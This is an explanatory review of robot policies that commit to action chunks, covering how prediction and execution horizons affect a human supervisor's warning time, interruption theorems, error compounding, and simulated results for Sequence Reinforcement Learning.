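# Inspecting and overriding learned policies that commit to action sequences

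## What committing to a sequence of actions means

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does. The rule is now usually a neural network, which engineers train on recordings of people doing a task (imitation learning) or by rewarding it for actions that turn out well (reinforcement learning). A reactive policy takes a new observation before every action. Many newer policies instead output a sequence of future actions from one observation, and the machine carries out part or all of the sequence before the policy receives another observation. Because these actions are listed in advance, a person or program could in principle read the list and intervene before the machine carries out a bad action.

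*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that stacked cups, folded a cloth and closed a lid, among other tasks. A large general-purpose AI model took in three camera views and gave instructions in words. A smaller, faster policy turned those instructions into motion, ten actions at a time, with each action a set of target positions for the arm's joints. Suppose a person reaches for a cup just after the policy has output its ten actions. A reactive policy would have the hand in its next camera image and could steer the arm away at the next action. An arm that runs through all ten actions first would keep following a plan made before the hand appeared.

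Two numbers describe such a policy. The prediction horizon, H, is the number of future actions the policy outputs each time the machine queries it. The execution horizon, B, is the number of those actions, from 1 to H, that the machine carries out before the next query. During those B actions the machine acts open loop, meaning that no new observation affects what it does. It acts closed loop when every new observation affects what it does. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. The paper points out that designers can vary the two horizons separately, and that action chunks, as robotics papers call these sequences, become outdated when objects move.

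For the person at the table, the time the actions take matters more than how many there are. That time is the number of actions, B, multiplied by the interval between them. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put the longest open-loop stretches in leading imitation-learning systems at half a second to a second.

### Commitment and preview

Suppose a policy outputs fifty actions per query, the arm performs fifty actions a second, and the machine queries the policy again after every twenty-five. Each query then yields one second of predicted motion. The arm is committed to the first half-second and will carry it out unless someone or something stops it. The second half-second is a forecast that the next query will replace, possibly with something very similar. If a screen previewed the whole second, the latter half of the preview could still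 change.

In real systems, the boundary between committed and revisable actions can fall within a single sequence. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a method that computes the next sequence while the robot is still executing the current one. In its worked example, the policy outputs sixteen actions, and computing them takes as long as four actions take to run. When the computation starts, eleven actions remain from the old sequence. The robot will have performed the first four before any new ones are ready, so the algorithm freezes them. It may change the other seven, but it pulls each towards its old value with a weight of c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1). As c falls from 7/8 for the first of these seven to 1/8 for the last, the weight drops from about 0.71 to about 0.01. The last five actions of the new sequence have no old values to match.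 A supervisor looking at the eleven remaining actions could not tell from their values alone where the four near-certain actions end and the seven increasingly tentative ones begin.

The planned movement can change substantially at that boundary. In an example from Black and colleagues, the current sequence takes the robot over an obstacle, while the newly computed one goes underneath and arrives seven steps after the observation it is based on. Their algorithm is designed largely to prevent such switches, because a sudden jump from one path to the other produces violent accelerations. The example also shows the limits of a preview that the policy can revise, since someone could approve the upper path and the robot might not follow it.

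Computing time also limits how short a commitment can be. A robot that keeps moving while its policy computes must keep executing old actions until the new ones arrive. Black and colleagues cite a delay of 321 milliseconds for one VLA that engineers had already optimised for speed. At fifty actions a second, the robot executes sixteen actions during that delay, and no new observation can change them. B can also change during a task. Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, trained a small add-on module that chooses B for each sequence, from 1 to H, based on the current observation and the proposed actions. A supervisor of such a robot needs to see the current value of B as well as the sequence to know how many of the actions the robot is committed to.

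### Three designs on one scale

The two horizons give a simple way to place different controllers.

| Design | Actions predicted (H) | Actions executed per query (B) | Predicted but still open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | 1 | 1 | none |
| Model predictive control | many | 1 | H − 1 |
| Policy that executes its whole sequence | many | H | none |

Model predictive control, an older engineering method, uses a mathematical model of the machine to compute the best sequence of actions over the next H steps. The controller performs only the first action, observes again and recomputes the rest. Walking robots in published work replan this way every 4 to 33 milliseconds. Most robot policies that output sequences fall between the second and third rows, with B often around half of H.

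A controller of the kind in the middle row always has a plan to inspect but rarely commits to it, so people can examine its future moves without letting the machine run unobserved. For learned policies, Zeng and colleagues likewise argue against executing long sequences open loop, but say explicitly that they are not arguing against predicting them. They also note that the best-performing robots in reinforcement learning and model predictive control replan as fast as they can, which makes long execution horizons largely a practice of imitation learning.

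Once a machine commits to a list of actions, new observations cannot change them, so a reader of the list knows which command the machine will issue at each step. But the machine also cannot respond to the hand on the table while it carries out those actions, and someone would want to override it in that situation.

### The claim

The suggestion that committed sequences help with supervision comes from *Overcoming Slow Decision Frequencies in Continuous Control* (Patel and Siegelmann, ICLR 2025). The paper introduced Sequence Reinforcement Learning, which trains a policy to output long action sequences so that slow hardware can still control fast movement. In the discussion section, Patel and Siegelmann write that generating long sequences from a single state "can enhance the explainability of the policy" and give people or other systems a chance to override it early if safety is in doubt.

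Patel and Siegelmann make this claim in one sentence, as a possible benefit, and report no test of either half of it in the main text or the appendix. They ran their policies on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or making a jointed figure walk, and measured how much reward the policies earned when they received observations more or less often. Nobody read a sequence, tried to predict behaviour from one, or interrupted one. The missing tests don't count against the algorithm, which had a different purpose, but support for the claim has to come from other work. Both "explainability" and "override" also need precise definitions before any evidence can count for or against the claim.

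### What inspection can mean

A person who inspects a machine may want to know what it is about to do, or why. Research on automated planning has long treated these as separate problems. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions, and lists the questions people tend to ask: why did you do that, why not something else, why is your way safer or cheaper than mine, and why do you need to replan now? Reading out the plan answers none of them. In the paper's example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would no longer have had the flexibility to do it during the evening peak, hours later. The purpose of a robot policy's action may likewise lie beyond H, in which case even a perfect display of the sequence would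 not show it.

Fox and colleagues also describe what software would have to do to properly answer "why not something else?" It would run the plan up to the disputed step, insert the person's alternative, plan again from there and compare the two outcomes. This requires a model that predicts the results of actions. Sequence Reinforcement Learning uses such a learned model in training, but the finished policy runs without it, which Patel and Siegelmann consider an advantage because it saves computation. An operator who wanted these comparisons would have to keep the model and run it alongside the policy.

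Research on displays for people who work with robots makes a similar division. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews a model with three independent levels of information: the machine's current state, goals and plans; its reasoning; and its forecast of what will happen, with its uncertainty. A later version, in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), moves planned actions to the third level, next to predicted outcomes. The two versions put plans at different levels, but both keep them separate from the reasoning.

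*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) calls behaviour predictable when an observer who has seen the beginning can correctly foresee the rest, and legible when the beginning reveals the goal. A displayed sequence shows the rest of the movement, at least as far as H, so the observer doesn't have to predict it, but it does much less to reveal the goal. If ten actions carry the robot arm's gripper towards the gap between two cups, the person at the table knows where the gripper will be in a moment but not which cup it is going for. The word "explainability" in the original claim is therefore safe only in the narrower sense of showing what the robot will do next, not why.

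### What an override can be

An override is any outside act that stops, slows, replaces or takes over a policy's actions. For high-risk systems, the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The rule does not mention slowing down, which may be the most useful option for a robot near a person. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds taking over manual control.

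A supervisor needs only a suspicion that something is wrong to press stop. Replacing a sequence requires having a better one ready, and taking over requires the skill and controls to drive the machine from whatever position it is in. Seeing the sequence early might be enough for deciding to stop it but of little use for taking over.

### Four conditions

The claim holds in practice only if the supervisor can understand the sequence, the sequence matches what the machine will execute, the supervisor sees it in time, and something safer can be done instead. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a related but broader list of what a person overseeing any AI system needs, which consists of causal power over the system, knowledge of the situation (they call it epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. Understanding, accuracy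 and much of timing fall under knowledge, and having a safer alternative falls under causal power. Their list also includes the overseer's motives, which a display of actions cannot supply.

A list of actions can be hard to understand. The simulated humanoid in Patel and Siegelmann's tests takes 17 numbers per action, so a sixteen-action sequence contains 272 numbers, each a joint torque. A program can draw target positions as a translucent arm on a screen, but torques have to be run through a simulator before anyone can see the movement they will produce. The direct evidence on whether people understand such plans comes from experiments that show people a machine's plan and ask them what the machine will do. Simulations in which a program tries to predict an agent's behavior from its plan also help, but they show only that the plan contains the information, and a person might still fail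 to extract it.

A sequence can fail to match what follows in two ways. The policy may revise it, as with the path around the obstacle, and commitment removes that risk. The same commands may also produce a different movement, for example if a cup slips or somebody nudges the arm. Commitment doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the commands, and the risk grows the longer the robot runs open loop. The relevant evidence comes from robot experiments that compare a predicted path with the actual one or check a sequence against obstacles before the arm moves, and from simulations that add disturbances.

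Whether a supervisor can interrupt a sequence in time depends on who or what is watching. By Patel and Siegelmann's figures, people need at least 150 milliseconds to react, while sixteen actions of their simulated walker last 128 milliseconds. Calculation can settle only some of the timing question, because human supervisors are not always ready to react. Experiments with people and records from deployed machines can help with the rest. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A runtime monitor, software that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure seems likely, does not have such lapses in attention. Tests of a monitor have to report how early its alarms come and its false-alarm rate, the share of otherwise successful runs in which it raises an alarm.

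The last condition is easy to overlook because stopping sounds safe. A gripper that halts while closed on somebody's fingers keeps holding them, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to offer influence but make no relevant difference. The supervisor needs a fallback manoeuvre that is known to bring the machine to a safe state and is available from its current position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the consequences of possible interventions among the things an overseer must know. A displayed sequence shows what will happen if nobody intervenes, so the overseer needs another source of information about the consequences of intervening. Experiments in which a robot brakes or switches to a fallback partway through a sequence can show whether a safer option existed,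 and accident investigations can show whether anyone managed to use it.

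## What theory says about warning time and the cost of not looking

When a policy commits to a sequence of actions, a supervisor gets more notice of the later ones. The policy outputs the whole sequence at once. If d is the time between actions, and we ignore the policy's computing time for now, the machine performs the action at position j, counting from 0, j × d after the sequence appears. This interval is the action's binding notice, because once the sequence appears, the machine will perform the action unless someone intervenes. Binding notice ranges from zero for the first action, which runs immediately, to (B − 1) × d for the last committed action, at position B − 1.

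If H exceeds B, the supervisor also sees a forecast of later actions. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses H = 30, B = 10 and twenty actions a second for a robot arm whose operator sees its plan. With these settings, the action due at step 34 first appears when the robot queries the policy at step 10, as position 24 of that sequence, 1.2 seconds ahead. It appears again at step 20, 0.7 seconds ahead, and at step 30, 0.2 seconds ahead. Each query may change it, and only the last version is binding. Because queries come every B steps, the earliest forecast of any action falls between H − B and H − 1 steps ahead, except at the start of a run.

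| Settings | Binding notice | Earliest forecast, open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| H = 30, B = 10, 50 ms per action | 0 to 0.45 s | 1.0 to 1.45 s |
| H = B = 16, 50 ms per action | 0 to 0.75 s | none |
| H = B = 16, 8 ms per action | 0 to 0.12 s | none |

The 8 and 50 millisecond steps come from two simulated bodies that Patel and Siegelmann list, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Even the fastest person needs 150 milliseconds to react, and at 8 milliseconds per action the whole sequence is over before then. At 50 milliseconds, someone that fast would be too late to stop the first three actions but could stop the other thirteen. Patel and Siegelmann put human reaction times for complex tasks at up to several seconds. A supervisor who needs a full second to understand a plan could not stop any committed action in any row of the table. In the first row, that supervisor could still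 use the forecast, but might stop the robot over a movement that the next query would have changed anyway.

Longer commitments help only partly, because the opening actions of each sequence always come too soon for a person to react. If a person needs one second, a two-second sequence gives them enough notice for its second half but not its first. Very long commitments can also make the robot worse at its task. Zeng and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which success peaks at an intermediate execution horizon, then falls as the policy becomes less reactive.

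### The deadline for an override

Spotting a bad action is only the start of an override. The supervisor has to read the sequence, decide that something is wrong and give a command, and the machine then has to reach a safe state. All of it must fit within the time that remains:

time to read + time to decide + time to stop ≤ time until the hazard

If a person reads and decides in 150 milliseconds, an optimistic assumption, and the arm takes 200 milliseconds to brake, stopping the arm takes 350 milliseconds in total. At 50 milliseconds per action, the person can prevent a collision that would happen at position 7 or later. At 8 milliseconds per action, the collision would have to be at position 44 or later, far beyond the end of a sixteen-action sequence. A program that checks the sequence in 10 milliseconds reduces the total to 210 milliseconds, since the arm still needs 200 to brake. The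 program can prevent collisions from position 5 onwards with 50-millisecond actions, but it can't prevent any in the sixteen-action sequence with 8-millisecond actions.

A supervisor's time to intervene starts when the sequence appears or when the hazard becomes visible, whichever is later. The sequence shows only the machine's own commands, and a supervisor has no reason to object to a movement towards an empty spot on the table until a hand enters that spot. If the hand appears 300 milliseconds into the sequence and the gripper would reach it at 600, the supervisor has 300 milliseconds to act, even though the sequence has been on the screen from the start. Commitment creates a particular danger when something changes after the policy's last observation, and in those cases the hazard always appears after the sequence does.

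### Holding a sequence for review

A designer could give the supervisor more time by having the machine display each sequence and wait before starting it. A wait of W seconds adds W to the notice for every action, including the first, and to the age of the observation behind it. If computing takes no time, the notice and the observation's age both equal W + j × d for the action at position j. To give a second's binding notice of an action, the machine must base that action on information at least a second old.

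Computing time makes the exchange slightly worse because it ages the observation without adding notice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute and issues an action every 20 milliseconds. Successive actions rest on observations that are 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds old, and so on, while the binding notice is 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds. If the machine also held the sequence for half a second before starting, the first action would come with 500 milliseconds of notice and rest on an observation 600 milliseconds old.

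How much the delay matters depends on what can change in the meantime. An arm at rest in front of a closed drawer loses only time by waiting for approval, but an arm already in motion has to keep carrying out actions it committed to earlier. For example, with H = 30 and B = 10, a designer could have the robot execute positions 20 to 29 of each sequence instead of positions 0 to 9. Every action would then come with at least a second of binding notice, but the robot would react to everything at least a second late.

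A delayed policy gives more even notice of its actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that compute a new action at every step from an observation a fixed number of steps old. The study was not about supervision, but a machine using such a policy could announce each action as soon as the observation came in. With a delay of ten steps at twenty actions a second, every action after the first half-second would come with half a second of notice, whereas an ordinary ten-action sequence at that speed gives between zero and 0.45 seconds. The drawback is that every action, not only the last few in a sequence, is based on old information.

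During any such wait, the supervisor sees the current scene but the machine does not. So part of the supervisor's job is to compare an old plan with a new situation, which a reactive policy would have done itself.

### Why an ideal controller never gains by not looking

If observing carries no penalty, observing more often cannot lower the best return (total reward from a run) that a controller can achieve. A closed-loop controller could ignore its observations and carry out the same list of actions as an open-loop controller. It can therefore use any open-loop plan as well as plans that respond to events, so its best plan is at least as good as the best open-loop plan.

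Committing to a sequence of actions works as well as observing before each action when nothing the controller could observe would change its best action. This happens in a fully predictable world, where the controller can work out all later observations from the first. It also happens in an unpredictable world if the same next action is best however things turn out. For example, a robot dropping a ball into a wide bin has no use for further observations once it has opened its gripper over the middle.

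The argument assumes that the closed-loop controller has memory, because it must keep track of its place in the list of actions. Many learned policies react only to the latest observation, and a list of actions can outperform them. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, people demonstrating how to open a drawer gripped the handle and then paused for several steps, during which hardly anything in view changed. A policy without memory cannot distinguish the first of these steps from the last, so it learns to wait with some probability and pull with some probability. A sequence can include the right number of waiting steps.

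### The blocked route

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a choice that shows what a controller loses by fixing its actions in advance. A machine can reach its goal by a short route or a safe but less rewarding detour. An obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage of the short route. Suppose each side is equally likely to be blocked, and the machine can see which one is blocked only after it enters the short route. Suppose also that the reward is 10 for succeeding by the short route, 0 for taking a blocked passage and 7 for taking the detour.

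A closed-loop policy enters, looks, takes the open side and earns 10 every time. An open-loop planner has to choose a complete list of actions in advance. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each earn 10 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 5. The planner therefore takes the detour, which earns 7 and is the best list available to it.

Frequent replanning does not necessarily fix this. Nuijten and de Vries note that a controller may replan after every observation and still compare only fixed lists of actions when it chooses its first step. Such a controller values both ways into the short route at 5, so it takes the detour and never reaches the place where it could have seen the obstacle. It does not consider the plan "enter, then take whichever side is open". A list of future actions on a supervisor's screen cannot express that plan either. A good closed-loop controller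 might display "enter, then left" and still go right in half of the runs because it sees on entering that the left side is blocked.

Now add a supervisor to the machine that plans open loop, and let it commit to entering and turning left. When the left side is open, it earns 10. When the left side is blocked, the supervisor ought to notice and send it right, which also earns 10, but the supervisor misses a share m of these cases. The expected return is

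½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − m) × 10 = 10 − 5m

and this beats the detour only if m is below 0.6. A perfect supervisor brings the machine up to the 10 of the closed-loop policy, and an absent one leaves it at 5. Commitment has moved the work of reacting from the policy to the supervisor, and the value of the whole arrangement now depends on how well the supervisor does that work.

The limit of 0.6 is lenient because it assumes that hitting the obstacle earns nothing and that the supervisor never intervenes unnecessarily. If hitting the obstacle earns −20 instead, the expected return becomes 10 − 15m, and the supervisor may miss no more than a fifth of the blocked cases. If it still earns nothing, but the supervisor wrongly sends the machine into the blocked side in a share f of the runs where left was open, the return falls to 10 − 5m − 5f, so m + f has to stay below 0.6.

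The kind of override matters even more. Suppose the supervisor can only stop the machine and have it back out, and that a run which ends this way is worth 4. The expected return is then 7 − 2m, so even a supervisor who never misses a blocked case only matches the return from the detour. Warning time also affects m. If the obstacle comes into view 300 milliseconds before the collision, and the person and the brakes together need 350, the supervisor will miss every blocked case, however alert they are.

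### When interrupting is sure to help

In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) prove a theorem about when a reinforcement learning agent does better by breaking off a multi-step action than by finishing it. They call such an action an option. An option has a rule for choosing its steps and a rule for when it ends. Its next step may depend on everything that has happened since it began, including how many steps have passed, so a fixed list of actions is also an option.

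The theorem compares two values at each moment. Q is the expected return if the machine finishes the current option and then carries on as usual. V is the expected return if it drops the option now and lets its policy choose again. If the machine interrupts an option only when Q is below V, its expected return from every starting state is at least as high as before, and strictly higher from any state that could lead to an interruption.

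The proof begins with a machine that may interrupt its current option but will finish all later ones. If no occasion to interrupt arises, the run is unchanged. If one does, interrupting raises the machine's expected return. Its average return is therefore at least as high as it would be without interruption. Repeating the argument for each later option extends the result to a machine that may interrupt at any time.

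In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a machine crosses an open space using seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. If it finishes every option, it needs at least 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption, it turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is worth more than continuing, so it cuts corners and arrives in 474 steps. The best possible step-by-step policy takes 425. In *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) prove the same result for machines that run indefinitely and aim for the highest reward per step.

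The theorem suits human supervision because the overseer needs to know only which of the two values is larger and does not have to interrupt at every opportunity. If the overseer misses some chances, the machine still does at least as well as it would have unsupervised. On the blocked route, for example, the supervised machine earns at least the 5 it would have earned alone, whatever the value of m. But the detour earns more than 5. The theorem only compares a committed policy with and without interruptions, so it does not show that committing was wise in the first place.

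The guarantee also assumes that the overseer knows the machine's current situation, what will happen if the sequence runs to its end, and what will happen if it does not. The displayed sequence helps only with predicting what will happen if it runs to its end. If the overseer interrupts when Q is in fact higher than V, the interruption makes things worse. An overseer whose estimates of Q and V may each be off by as much as e can keep the guarantee by interrupting only when V appears to exceed Q by more than 2e, but this rule misses some useful interruptions.

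V is the value of letting the machine's own policy choose again. On the blocked route, an interruption helps only if the policy would turn right when queried a second time. The theorem covers pressing a stop button, which is a different act, only if stopping is one of the machine's options and the overseer knows the value of stopping from the current position. The theorem also assumes that the switch is instant, so a person who needs half a second to interrupt has to compare the values at the machine's position half a second later. The return counts only what the designer rewarded, so if the reward doesn't include harm to someone's fingers, an interruption that raises the return may still endanger them.

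### Why commitment can help a learned policy

The argument for constant observation applies to the best possible closed-loop policy, which engineers do not have. A learned policy makes small errors, and each one moves the machine to a position slightly unlike those in its training recordings, where the policy tends to err more. If the machine observes at every step, these deviations immediately affect the policy's next action, and the errors can compound.

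Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that executing sequences can keep errors from compounding. Their result depends on open-loop stability, which means that two runs of a machine with the same commands from slightly different positions converge. After k steps, the distance between the runs is at most Cρ^k times the initial distance, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. The effect of a wrong command fades in the same way. While the machine runs open loop, the policy cannot respond badly to an earlier error, so the error has time to fade.

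A simplified calculation shows how long a sequence has to be. Suppose each query can multiply a deviation by up to A, because the policy responds badly to an unfamiliar position, and each step after it multiplies the deviation by ρ, which is less than 1. Over a sequence of B actions, the deviation changes by a factor of at most A × ρ^B, which is below 1 if B is greater than log A / log(1/ρ). With A = 20, fourteen actions are enough if ρ = 0.8, and twenty-nine if deviations fade more slowly, with ρ = 0.9. The full theorem has the same logarithmic form. Once sequences are long enough, the error over a whole run stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's recordings, however long the task lasts. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite showed that a broad class of smooth policies that choose one action at a time can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of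 the task, even when the machine and the expert are both stable.

In this analysis, the machine has to execute the sequence to get the benefit. A policy that predicts a long sequence but replans after the first action does not get it. Committing beyond the required length adds little.

The assumptions are strong. The machine and its surroundings must be deterministic and open-loop stable, and the policies must respond smoothly, so that a small change in position produces a small change in action. Robot arms often come close to stability because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its target positions. A pendulum balanced on its end is unstable, so an error in its commands grows until it falls. Zhang and colleagues call action chunking "not a silver bullet" for this reason. For unstable systems, they instead disturb the expert during some of the recordings so that the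 training data includes recoveries. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, examined whether real errors shrink in the required way and found that states where they clearly do are rare.

Lazzati and colleagues reach a related result without assuming that errors fade. In their setting, which is also deterministic and smooth, a deviation does not grow by itself, but the policy's reactions can amplify it. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the policy's average error on the demonstrator's states. A policy that reacts to the current state can lose return of order 2^T × ε. If a sequence policy fits the demonstrator to within ε over its whole sequence, executing k actions at a time loses at most order (k + 1)^(T/k) × ε. For a 100-step task, the multiplier on ε is about 10^30 for the reactive policy, about 26 billion for k = 10, and 2,601 for k =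 50.

These figures are worst cases and don't show how fast errors usually build up. A bound of 26 billion times a small error is too loose to be useful in practice. For robots whose actions are target positions, Lazzati and colleagues derive much lower rates, on the order of T² × ε for the reactive policy and T²/k × ε for the sequence. With T = 100 and k = 10, these are 10,000 × ε and 1,000 × ε.

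The delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step from an observation k steps old, has the same bound as the sequence. In this analysis, the benefit therefore comes from using older observations, which the policy's own errors have had less time to distort, and not from commitment itself. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that replanning at every step loses the benefit, because their replanning policy uses the newest observation. The shared bound also removes one objection to a delayed policy, which could give a supervisor equal notice of every action, because by this measure its errors compound no faster than those of a policy that executes sequences.

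None of these results contradicts the blocked-route example. There the machine had to respond to an obstacle whose position it could not have known, whereas the theorems on learned policies concern a machine that responds badly to its own mistakes in a world without surprises. A real robot faces both problems, so an intermediate sequence length B may suit it best. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off with a fixed penalty c for each switch between sequences and a penalty of a × B × log B for drift within each sequence, where a sets how fast the drift grows. The total per action is c/B + a × log B, which is lowest when B is about c/a. If c is ten times a, the total in units of a is 10 at B = 1, about 3.3 at B = 10 and about 3.7 at B = 30. The single best value follows from the assumed shape of the drift, and the paper presents the model as a proof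 that an optimum exists, not as a way to find it. The model also has no term for supervision, so the B that performs best may not give anyone useful warning.

### When recorded successes mislead

Policies that learn from reward can also overvalue action sequences. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) analyses methods in which a second network, the critic, learns from recorded runs how much return a whole sequence of actions will bring. Those runs may come from someone who was watching while they acted. In an expert's recordings of the blocked route, "enter, then left" always succeeds, because the expert turned left only when the left side was open. A critic trained on them would value that sequence at 10, although a machine that executes it without looking earns 5. The machine would then reject the detour and do worse. A supervisor who saw the estimate of 10 next to the planned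 moves could be falsely reassured.

Li and colleagues describe the size of this problem with a number ε. It limits how far the outcomes of the recorded runs may differ from the outcomes of replaying the same actions blind, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. On the blocked route ε is 0.5, since the recordings always end in success and blind replays do so half the time. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If the recordings of an optimal closed-loop policy satisfy this limit, then the best policy that commits to B actions at a time falls short of it by at most

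εγ / ((1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γ^B))

When ε is zero, the gap is zero, so open and closed loop again perform equally well. With γ = 0.99, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most about 9.5, compared with a highest possible return of 100. Li and colleagues also construct problems where the gap reaches the upper bound, so no tighter guarantee is possible under these assumptions.

This concerns the best committed policy, and a policy learned from the critic may do far worse. A small average mismatch can hide a rare sequence that succeeded by luck, and a learner that maximizes value will choose it. Li and colleagues show that such a learner can lose almost half of the highest possible return even when ε is tiny and the recordings contain the best sequences. To rule this out, they require the mismatch to be small for each recorded sequence separately and for an optimal policy's sequences, and the recordings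 to include what that policy would do. With the same numbers as before, the loss is then at most about 27 out of 100, however poor the rest of the recordings are.

They also consider a machine that learns to value whole sequences but performs only the first action before it looks again. This can come close to the best closed-loop policy in cases where executing the same sequences in full falls far short. One condition is that, within each source of recordings, the state and the first action largely determine how well the next B steps turn out, as when an arm always lifts a cube after grasping it. The other is that the state and the whole sequence largely determine that outcome across all the recordings combined. Such a machine could still display a long list of intended moves, but it would not be committed to any of them in advance.

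## Simulation experiments on how well committed policies perform

Supervising committed sequences is worthwhile only if a machine can do its job while following them. Patel and Siegelmann's simulated tests of Sequence Reinforcement Learning (SRL) give some idea of how well it can.

### How Sequence Reinforcement Learning works

SRL trains three neural networks at the same time. The actor is the policy, which takes one state and outputs J actions. The model takes a state and a single action and predicts the next state. The critic takes the same inputs as the model and estimates the return that will follow.

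The actor produces its sequence one action at a time, using a gated recurrent unit, a small network with a memory. The unit takes the previous action as input, and its output sets the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the actor draws the next action. Since the unit can run any number of times, the actor can output two actions or thirty from the same state.

A simpler design would treat the whole sequence as one large action and give it one score. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and a single score would not show which of sixteen actions had spoiled the result. SRL's critic therefore scores each action separately. To do so it needs the state in which each action would happen. Recorded runs cannot supply those states, because they stop applying as soon as the actor changes its first action, so the learned model fills them in. One update of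 the actor runs as follows:

1. The actor takes a recorded state s₀ and outputs J actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
2. The model predicts s₁ from s₀ and a₀, then s₂ from s₁ and a₁, up to the state before the last action.
3. The critic estimates the return Q for each pair of state and action.
4. The algorithm adjusts the actor to increase the sum, over all J actions, of Q(sⱼ, aⱼ) − α log π(aⱼ | sⱼ).

In the last step, π is the probability the actor gave to the action, and α is a weight. This term rewards the actor for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring. It comes from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard one-step method that SRL builds on.

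The critic learns only from real transitions, so the model's mistakes affect which states the critic scores but not how it learns to score them. During training, the system computes a predicted state and a value for every action in a sequence. A supervisor would find both useful, but the finished policy runs without the model and critic that produce them.

### The Frequency-Averaged Score

Patel and Siegelmann ran each trained policy at sequence lengths from 1 to 30 and plotted its performance against how often it received an observation. The Frequency-Averaged Score (FAS) is the normalised area under that curve. A policy that kept its full performance at every frequency would score close to 1, and one that worked only when it observed at every step would score close to 0.

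The experiments used 11 simulated control tasks. SRL was trained with J set to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each result was averaged over five trials. For comparison, SAC was trained at its normal time step and at steps 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as long. A SAC policy outputs only one action per observation, so it repeats that action until the next observation arrives.

| Task | Best SAC score | Best SRL score | J for best SRL score |
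|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.50 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.56 | 0.84 | 16 |
| Hopper | 0.26 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Walker2d | 0.23 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.54 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.28 | 16 |
| Humanoid | 0.18 | 0.46 | 16 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.34 | 0.44 | 16 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4 |
| Reacher | 0.87 | 0.96 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 0.54 | 0.42 | 16 |

SRL more than doubled the best SAC score on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, and on the humanoid. On Walker2d, the gain of 0.05 is smaller than the spread between trials. On the inverted double pendulum, two linked rods balanced on end, every policy came close to failing, and SRL trained with J = 16 scored 0.02. Patel and Siegelmann suspect that the learned model was less accurate on these two tasks. In a preliminary test on Walker2d, they had the networks use a compressed, learned description of the state,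 and SRL became competitive at sixteen actions per observation. The double pendulum may be a harder case because it is unstable.

Even policies with the better scores, such as a humanoid policy with an FAS of 0.46, lose a good deal of their performance at the lower frequencies. Training on longer sequences also often made policies worse when observations were frequent. But FAS predicts how well a policy performs when observations are irregular. When Patel and Siegelmann randomly varied the gap between observations from 1 to 16 steps, performance correlated with FAS at 0.82 or higher on every task they tested except the double pendulum.

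The Generative Planning Method, an earlier algorithm, also outputs a plan from a single state, but it performed best when it executed only the first action. On four tasks it scored 0.41, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. A policy can therefore, at every step, produce a plan that would fail if the machine carried it out. Such a plan would be a poor guide for a supervisor trying to predict what the machine will do.

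The other comparison was with online planning, in which the actor chooses one action, the learned model predicts the next state, and the actor chooses again from there. Online planning scored 0.18 on the humanoid, against 0.46 for SRL's sequences, but it beat SRL on the inverted pendulum, 0.63 to 0.44. Patel and Siegelmann suggest that step-by-step predictions drift from what actually happens. A display that used the same model to turn a list of torques into a visible movement would have the same problem, and the drift would probably be worst on complicated bodies such as the humanoid, where people most need such a display.

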